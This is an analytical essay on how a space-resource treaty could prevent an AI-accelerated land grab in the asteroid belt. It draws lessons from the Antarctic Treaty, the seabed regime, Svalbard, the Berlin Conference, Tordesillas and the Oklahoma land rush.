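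The Moon Agreement's flaw is that it promises a regime for mining once mining is feasible but leaves the terms for later. By then, the leading countries will know they are ahead and will bargain for terms that favor them. A better rule would state in advance what happens if the talks fail. That default is hard to choose, because requiring every country to approve a project would let any one of them block all mining, while counting silence as approval would restrain nobody.

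A new pact would have to be harder to leave than the Outer Space Treaty. Any party to that treaty can withdraw on a year's notice, so a pact with the same terms could hold back a determined country for only a year. Rivals would at least get a warning if the country gave notice before it started building.

Forethought also proposes that any new space law allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement or proof that the purpose is scientific. It expects little opposition to this small addition, since hardly anyone plans to go. Scientific purpose could be difficult to prove, though, because an inspector might easily miss a 30-gram replicator like Armstrong and Sandberg's among a research probe's instruments. A limit on the mass or number of probes would be easier to check.

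A law that expires after 20 years may last too long if AI brings a century's worth of change in five years. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. That would track the pace of change better, but governments would have to agree on how much computation had taken place worldwide, including in secret data centres.

Early precedents may matter as much as new treaties. Forethought recommends norms for small projects that would still be acceptable at a much larger scale. For example, if states accept that a safety zone around one small factory can close off an asteroid, the same rule would let the owner of a million factories close off a million asteroids.

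Forethought complains that the people who could negotiate such rules don't take them seriously, presumably because they think rapid expansion is extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 30 years. Their doubt could make an agreement easier. A government that thinks the rule will never be triggered gives up nothing by accepting it, much as the superpowers gave up lunar land they had no use for. It would be far less willing to accept the rule once it had a working factory on an asteroid.

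## Treaties that stopped land grabs at earlier frontiers

Earlier frontiers provide some evidence about when governments will give up a claim. In Antarctica, rivals stopped making new claims. On the Arctic islands of Svalbard, governments gave one country the land and everyone else the right to use it. In Africa, the rules that European powers wrote for themselves in 1885 did little to slow their land grabs.

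### Antarctica

By the 1950s Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway claimed parts of Antarctica. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised none, but each kept a right to claim territory later, which the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) calls a "basis of claim".

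These countries wanted scientific prestige and a share of any minerals that turned up, though none expected to get rich from the ice soon. Above all, they wanted to keep rivals from having military bases there. Soviet scientists had recently built stations in the part that Australia claimed, which worried the Australian government a great deal.

Twelve countries signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), which left these disputes unsettled. Under Article IV, no country has to give up its claim or recognise another's, but none may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken its claim. The treaty therefore comes close to guaranteeing that a country loses nothing by arriving late. If Argentina builds a base, for example, Chile has no legal reason to build one in response.

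The treaty also bans military bases and weapons tests, and it makes cheating hard. The original members, and later ones that do substantial research in Antarctica, can send observers anywhere on the continent at any time, without notice. Observers can enter every station, board ships that are unloading, and take photographs from the air. The superpowers didn't accept inspections of their nuclear missiles at home until 1987. They probably accepted inspections in Antarctica much earlier because they had almost nothing to hide there.

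Leaving the treaty is difficult. A country can withdraw only if a review conference approves an amendment that then fails to take effect within two years, and withdrawal takes another two years. Any voting member has been able to call such a conference since 1991, but none has.

The Antarctic Treaty has held for more than sixty years, though claimants still prepare for the possibility that it will end. Argentina has sent families to live at one of its bases, where a baby was born in 1978. The birth adds nothing to Argentina's territorial claim while the treaty is in force, but a settled population could help that claim if the treaty ended.

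### How one refusal led to a mining ban

The 1959 Antarctic Treaty has no rules on mining. Interest in Antarctic oil grew after the price shocks of the 1970s, and in 1977 the members agreed to discourage exploration while they worked on rules. In June 1988, after six years of negotiation, they agreed on a minerals convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. It could take effect only if every country with a territorial claim joined, so any one of them could block it.

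Australia vetoed a convention that would have allowed regulated mining in Antarctica. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* describes how Prime Minister Bob Hawke announced on 22 May 1989 that his government wouldn't sign the convention and wanted a ban on mining instead. France joined the campaign that August. In October 1991 the voting members of the Antarctic Treaty adopted the Madrid Protocol, which prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research.

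Australia's refusal worked partly because companies were already holding off, so without a convention there was no mining. If mining had already been under way while the members negotiated rules, the same veto would have let it continue.

The ban on mining in Antarctica has no end date, though people often say it expires in 2048. Until 2048, lifting it requires every voting member to agree. After that, any voting member can ask for a review conference. A change would need the support of most members, including three-quarters of those that had a vote in 1991. Three-quarters of the current voting members would then have to ratify it, including every member that had a vote in 1991. A binding set of mining rules would also have to be in force.

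The *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, lets a country leave in one narrow case. If a review conference adopts a change to the ban and the change doesn't take effect within three years, any party can give notice and leave two years later. A country could therefore lawfully leave this way no earlier than 2053, and only after most of the others had voted to loosen the ban.

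### The deep seabed

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, gave a speech about the deep ocean floor. Parts of it are scattered with polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Pardo warned that the countries with the best technology would divide the seabed among themselves, put weapons on it and leave poor countries further behind. He proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind, under an international agency that he thought could earn about $6 billion a year by 1975.

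His estimate of the income was far too high, but it helped persuade governments that they needed rules, and in 1982 they adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) explains that no state can claim sovereignty over the seabed beyond national limits, and that countries must fairly share the benefits of mining it. The convention set up the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to control mining there.

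The convention reserves some mining sites for latecomers. A company that wants a site has to propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal value. The ISA then picks one half to reserve for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise. Since the company doesn't know which half it will get, it has no reason to make one worse than the other.

Other terms discouraged the countries most likely to mine from joining. The 1982 text limited seabed production to protect mines on land, and required companies to sell their technology to the ISA's enterprise. President Reagan refused to sign, and hardly any industrial country ratified the convention in its first decade. The United States had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, meant to apply only until the international talks finished. In 1984 it agreed with seven other industrial countries not to license overlapping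 sites, so even states outside the convention had a way to avoid disputes over nodules.

A second agreement in 1994 removed the production limits and the forced sale of technology, and gave the largest economies more say. Most industrial countries then joined. The American government signed the agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention.

Seabed rules that major powers could accept took 27 years from Pardo's speech and required large concessions. The delay did little harm because metal prices had fallen and nobody could mine nodules at a profit.

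### The American route around the seabed rules

The American law of 1980 is still in force. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. In January 2026 NOAA, the American ocean agency, began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, according to the Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with an American subsidiary, applied the next day to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, up from 25,000 in its earlier plan.

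Other firms followed. Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* covers the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the stretch of the Pacific between Mexico and Hawaii where most of the interest lies. The ISA has issued contracts there for 1.23 million square kilometres since 2001. Companies have applied for, or already hold, American rights to about half that area, and most of the applications came within a year and a half. Some of these areas overlap with ISA contracts, some with each other, and some with areas the ISA keeps in reserve.

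Nobody has begun commercial deep-sea mining anywhere, but by the end of September 2026 NOAA had certified an exploration application from The Metals Company, which means it judged the company and its plans adequate but hadn't yet issued a licence. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the agency had withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November the company said it expected a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The permit may take longer, since a NOAA official told an industry conference only that the first one would come within 12 months (van Dyke, *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two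 Months*).

The American government argues that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, as long as miners show reasonable regard for other states. The head of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) says any unilateral mining would violate international law. In July 2026 the ISA's members unanimously backed its exclusive right to regulate mining on the international seabed.

They were less firm with the company. That same month, the ISA's council extended an exploration contract held by The Metals Company's subsidiary in Nauru, according to Oceanographic Magazine's *Campaigners accuse ISA of enabling destructive deep-sea industry*. Parts of the company's American application overlap with areas its subsidiaries hold under ISA contracts. The company can therefore keep its exploration rights under international rules while it tries to mine under American ones.

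The International Seabed Authority (ISA) still has no rules for commercial mining. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) expects the talks to run into 2027, and 46 countries want a moratorium or a pause. Many companies with ISA contracts have spent much less on exploration than they planned, and they blame the missing rules. The delay has slowed the companies that work through the ISA, while an outsider goes ahead. Some countries that have waited may decide that waiting was foolish.

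The American move shows that a major power can ignore a regime it never joined. It's weaker evidence about whether members keep their commitments, since no member has yet authorised mining outside the ISA.

### Svalbard

Svalbard, which lies between Norway and the North Pole, belonged to no state when companies began to mine coal there around 1900. The companies staked overlapping claims and had no court to settle them. Norway, Sweden and Russia tried to design a joint government before the First World War, but failed.

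The Svalbard Treaty of 1920 gave the islands to Norway, but citizens and companies of every member country have the same right to fish, hunt and mine there as Norwegians. Norway can spend the taxes it raises on Svalbard only on Svalbard, and it can't build naval bases or fortifications there. A Danish commissioner examined the existing land claims, so companies that had arrived early didn't lose everything.

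Norway was an easy choice to hold sovereignty over Svalbard because it was too weak to threaten anybody. The timing also helped, since Germany had just lost the First World War and Russia was fighting a civil war, so neither took part in the negotiations. Their absence could have caused trouble later, but the Soviet Union recognised Norwegian sovereignty in 1924, joined the treaty in 1935 and kept its own coal mines on the islands.

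The Svalbard Treaty faced its hardest test in November 1944, when the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, demanded that Norway scrap it and share control of the islands. The Norwegians stalled, and their parliament rejected the idea in 1947. The Soviet Union could easily have taken the islands, but it already had access to their coal, and a seizure would have angered the Western powers.

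The Svalbard Treaty works less well at sea. Norway argues that the treaty's equal rights stop at the edge of its territorial waters, while the European Union has claimed that its boats may catch snow crab further out. Norway's Supreme Court sided with its government in 2023. Nobody had thought much about the seabed around the islands in 1920, so the treaty doesn't clearly cover it. The UN's draft principles on space resources could have the same weakness if they leave out sunlight and orbits.

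A treaty like Svalbard's would stop whoever owned the asteroid belt from shutting others out, but it wouldn't stop a rush, because whoever mined fastest would still get most of the ore. This hardly mattered on Svalbard, where a coal mine couldn't produce more coal mines. Asteroid mining equipment might be able to build copies of itself, so a small early lead could grow into a large one.

### Berlin, Tordesillas and Oklahoma

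Fourteen states met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885 to discuss trade and territory in Africa. They invited no Africans. Britain, France, Germany, Portugal and King Leopold II of Belgium all wanted land there, partly for markets and raw materials, and partly because each feared that a rival would use tariffs to shut others out of any land it took.

The conference agreed that a state taking new land on the African coast had to notify the others and maintain enough authority there to protect trade and existing rights. This test of *effective occupation* was supposed to stop governments from claiming places where they had done nothing but plant a flag. But it also meant that to keep a rival out, a government had to send officials and soldiers first.

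This rule had a limited effect. It applied only to coasts, Britain had made sure it didn't bind protectorates, and the scramble had already begun, with Germany taking its first African colonies in 1884, before the conference opened. Still, governments used occupation as an argument in later disputes inland, and nothing in the Berlin agreement gave anyone a reason to wait. Europeans controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914.

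The colonial powers divided Africa without going to war with each other. The result was a disaster for Africans, worst of all in Leopold's Congo, where millions died. Nobody lives on the asteroids, so dividing them would not repeat the greatest wrong of the scramble for Africa, but an orderly division could still leave out most of the world's people.

Space law could repeat the mistake of rewarding occupation, which a land grab requires. If states recognise safety zones only around working sites, a company that wants to keep others off an asteroid has to put a machine on it first.

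The Treaty of Tordesillas had a different weakness, because Portugal and Castile signed it without knowing what they were giving away. In 1494, a year after Columbus returned from his first voyage, they drew a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal would get new lands east of the line, and Castile would get those to the west. The treaty helped them avoid a war.

Spain and Portugal had no good way to check the line, because navigators couldn't yet measure longitude accurately. They planned a joint voyage to fix its position, but it never took place. When both claimed the Moluccas, the spice islands in present-day Indonesia, Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats in 1529 to settle the matter. Spain later colonised the Philippines, on Portugal's side of the line agreed in 1529, and the Portuguese pushed far past the original line in Brazil. Still, the two countries kept the peace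 fairly well, given their ambitions and poor maps.

The Treaty of Tordesillas divided the lands outside Europe between Spain and Portugal, but the powers it left out ignored it. Francis I of France supposedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that denied him a share of the world. French, English and Dutch ships crossed the line as soon as their countries could afford to send them. A deal between the United States and China to split the asteroid belt would likewise work only until a third country, or a company with its own AI systems, could build a factory in space.

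Even a single government with courts and an army can struggle to run an orderly land rush. New America's *Someday We'll Have to Deal With Squatters in Space* (2019) describes the Oklahoma land rush of 22 April 1889, when the American government opened part of Indian Territory to settlers. Anyone who entered early lost the right to claim land. But marshals, railway workers and land officials had permission to be there already, and they took many of the best plots.

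By 1892 the land office had about 5,000 disputed claims. The government usually cancelled the insiders' claims, but by then many of them had used the land or sold it. A temporary ban on claiming asteroids could have the same problem. Inspectors, scientists and companies running pilot mines would have good reasons to be in the belt before it opened to claims, and some could be ready to expand on the first day.

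### What the cases have in common

| Case | When the rules came | Expected value | Main rivals | Inspection | Legal exit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica, 1959 and 1991 | Before anyone could mine | Low, then uncertain | Seven claimants and two superpowers | Easy | Takes years and needs others' votes | Held |
| Deep seabed, 1982 and 1994 | Before mining paid | High in 1967, low in 1994, now rising | Industrial states and mining companies | Possible, but costly far out at sea | One year's notice | Held so far, under strain |
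| Svalbard, 1920 | After mining began | Modest | Norway, Sweden, Russia and foreign companies | Easy, with few settlements | No exit clause | Held on land, disputed at sea |
| Berlin, 1885 | After the race began | High, often exaggerated | About seven colonial powers | Hard inland | No exit clause | Didn't slow the race |
| Tordesillas, 1494 | Just after the first voyage | High but unknown | Two inside, several outside | Hard without longitude | No exit clause | Mostly held between the two |

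Exit clauses explain very little here. The Berlin and Tordesillas agreements had none, but countries found ways around the rules or had never accepted them. Ease of inspection fits the results better, since members could easily check on one another in Antarctica and on Svalbard. But five famous cases that differ in several ways can't show which condition mattered most.

### Whether there was anything worth taking

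A sceptic could explain most of the table just by expected value. On this view, countries left Antarctica and the seabed alone because nobody could make money there, and took Africa because they expected to profit.

Whaling supports the sceptic's case. In 1959 it was the only Antarctic industry that earned serious money, but the Antarctic Treaty didn't cover it, because Article VI preserves every state's rights on the high seas. Four of the five countries with Antarctic whaling fleets signed the treaty. A separate convention limited the catch, but Norway and the Netherlands left it that same year because the five couldn't agree on how to divide the catch. Soviet fleets secretly killed far more whales than they reported. By the early 1970s whalers had reduced the Antarctic blue whale to less than 1% of its original numbers.

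So several of the same governments showed restraint on land, where there was little to gain, but very little restraint at sea. Value wasn't the only difference, because countries could easily leave the whaling convention and foreign observers didn't sail with the fleets until 1972. Better inspection would have kept at least the Soviet Union from cheating on such a scale.

The seabed case also fits the sceptic's view. Industrial countries resisted strict rules while they expected large profits, and joined the treaty after those expected profits had receded. The American push began when demand for the metals rose again.

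Svalbard fits this pattern poorly, because companies were already mining coal there when the treaty was signed. The islands' value was modest, but the Soviet Union wanted them enough to demand a share, though it later dropped the demand. The Antarctic mining ban is a mixed case. Governments thought a mining industry was possible and had just spent six years writing rules for it when they gave it up, but no company was mining there yet.

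The United States and the Soviet Union each cared less about owning Antarctica than about keeping the other's weapons off it, so leaving it empty satisfied both. Leaving the asteroids empty could likewise satisfy governments that want them only because they fear what a rival could do with them, but not a government that wants them for their energy.

I'd put the objection's force somewhere in the middle.

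### Which conditions would hold in space

Some of the conditions that helped earlier treaties exist now. Governments would still give up little by promising to leave the belt alone. Only a few countries could plausibly start a land grab, and none of them has settlers or mines there to defend. Fear of rivals may also be a stronger motive than greed, as it was in Antarctica.

Most of these conditions would fade as AI made expansion practical and it became clear who was ahead. The United States leads in rocket launches, which may already make its leaders less interested in equal terms than they would be if they expected to arrive second.

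The largest difference is speed. Negotiators wrote the Madrid Protocol in just under a year, but its ban gained legal force more than eight and a half years after Hawke's refusal. Machinery that doubled every year would grow about 400-fold over that period. A single 1,000-tonne factory that doubled every month could use up the asteroid belt in half that time. The seabed talks took 27 years to get from speech to working regime, long enough for even yearly doublings to multiply the first factory more than a hundred million times.

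Governments can shorten the legal delay by applying a treaty provisionally before it formally takes effect. They did this with the 1994 seabed agreement for more than a year and a half, and they could do the same with a pact on asteroids. They could also sign the pact long before anyone is ready to launch, which would matter more.

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty would be harder to copy in space than it looks. It works because the main thing a country could gain from a base in Antarctica is a stronger legal claim to the land, and the treaty prevents that. A self-replicating factory in space would give its owner real power even if no court recognised its claim. A similar rule for space would therefore have to limit the machines, perhaps by requiring owners to switch off anything built beyond an agreed amount.

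Surprise inspections would also work less well in space than in Antarctica. An Antarctic research station changes little in the weeks it takes observers to get there, but industry on an asteroid could grow enormously before inspectors arrived.

A slow exit procedure would help if machinery doubled every year, because terms like the Madrid Protocol's would give rivals five years to respond to a country's withdrawal. If machinery doubled every month, the asteroid belt could be used up in less than five years, so a country willing to break the rules wouldn't bother to withdraw first.

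The seabed's system of reserved sites could be more useful. If every company that claimed an asteroid had to map a second one of equal value and leave it for others, latecomers would still have half the belt. Without such a rule, a follower that started a year late with monthly doublings could expect about 0.02%. But the leader would have to respect the reserve even after becoming thousands of times stronger than the follower, and American applicants are already asking for parts of the seabed that the ISA has set aside.

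Finally, a pact between the current leaders would have to admit newcomers, or they would ignore it as other European powers ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas. The Antarctic Treaty gives a vote to any member that does substantial research on the continent, and its membership has grown from 12 countries to more than 50. New members had decades to join, and none of them could have taken the continent in the meantime. If AI systems let a new country or company build its own seed factory within months, the founders of a space pact would have to offer that newcomer a place before it launched the factory.
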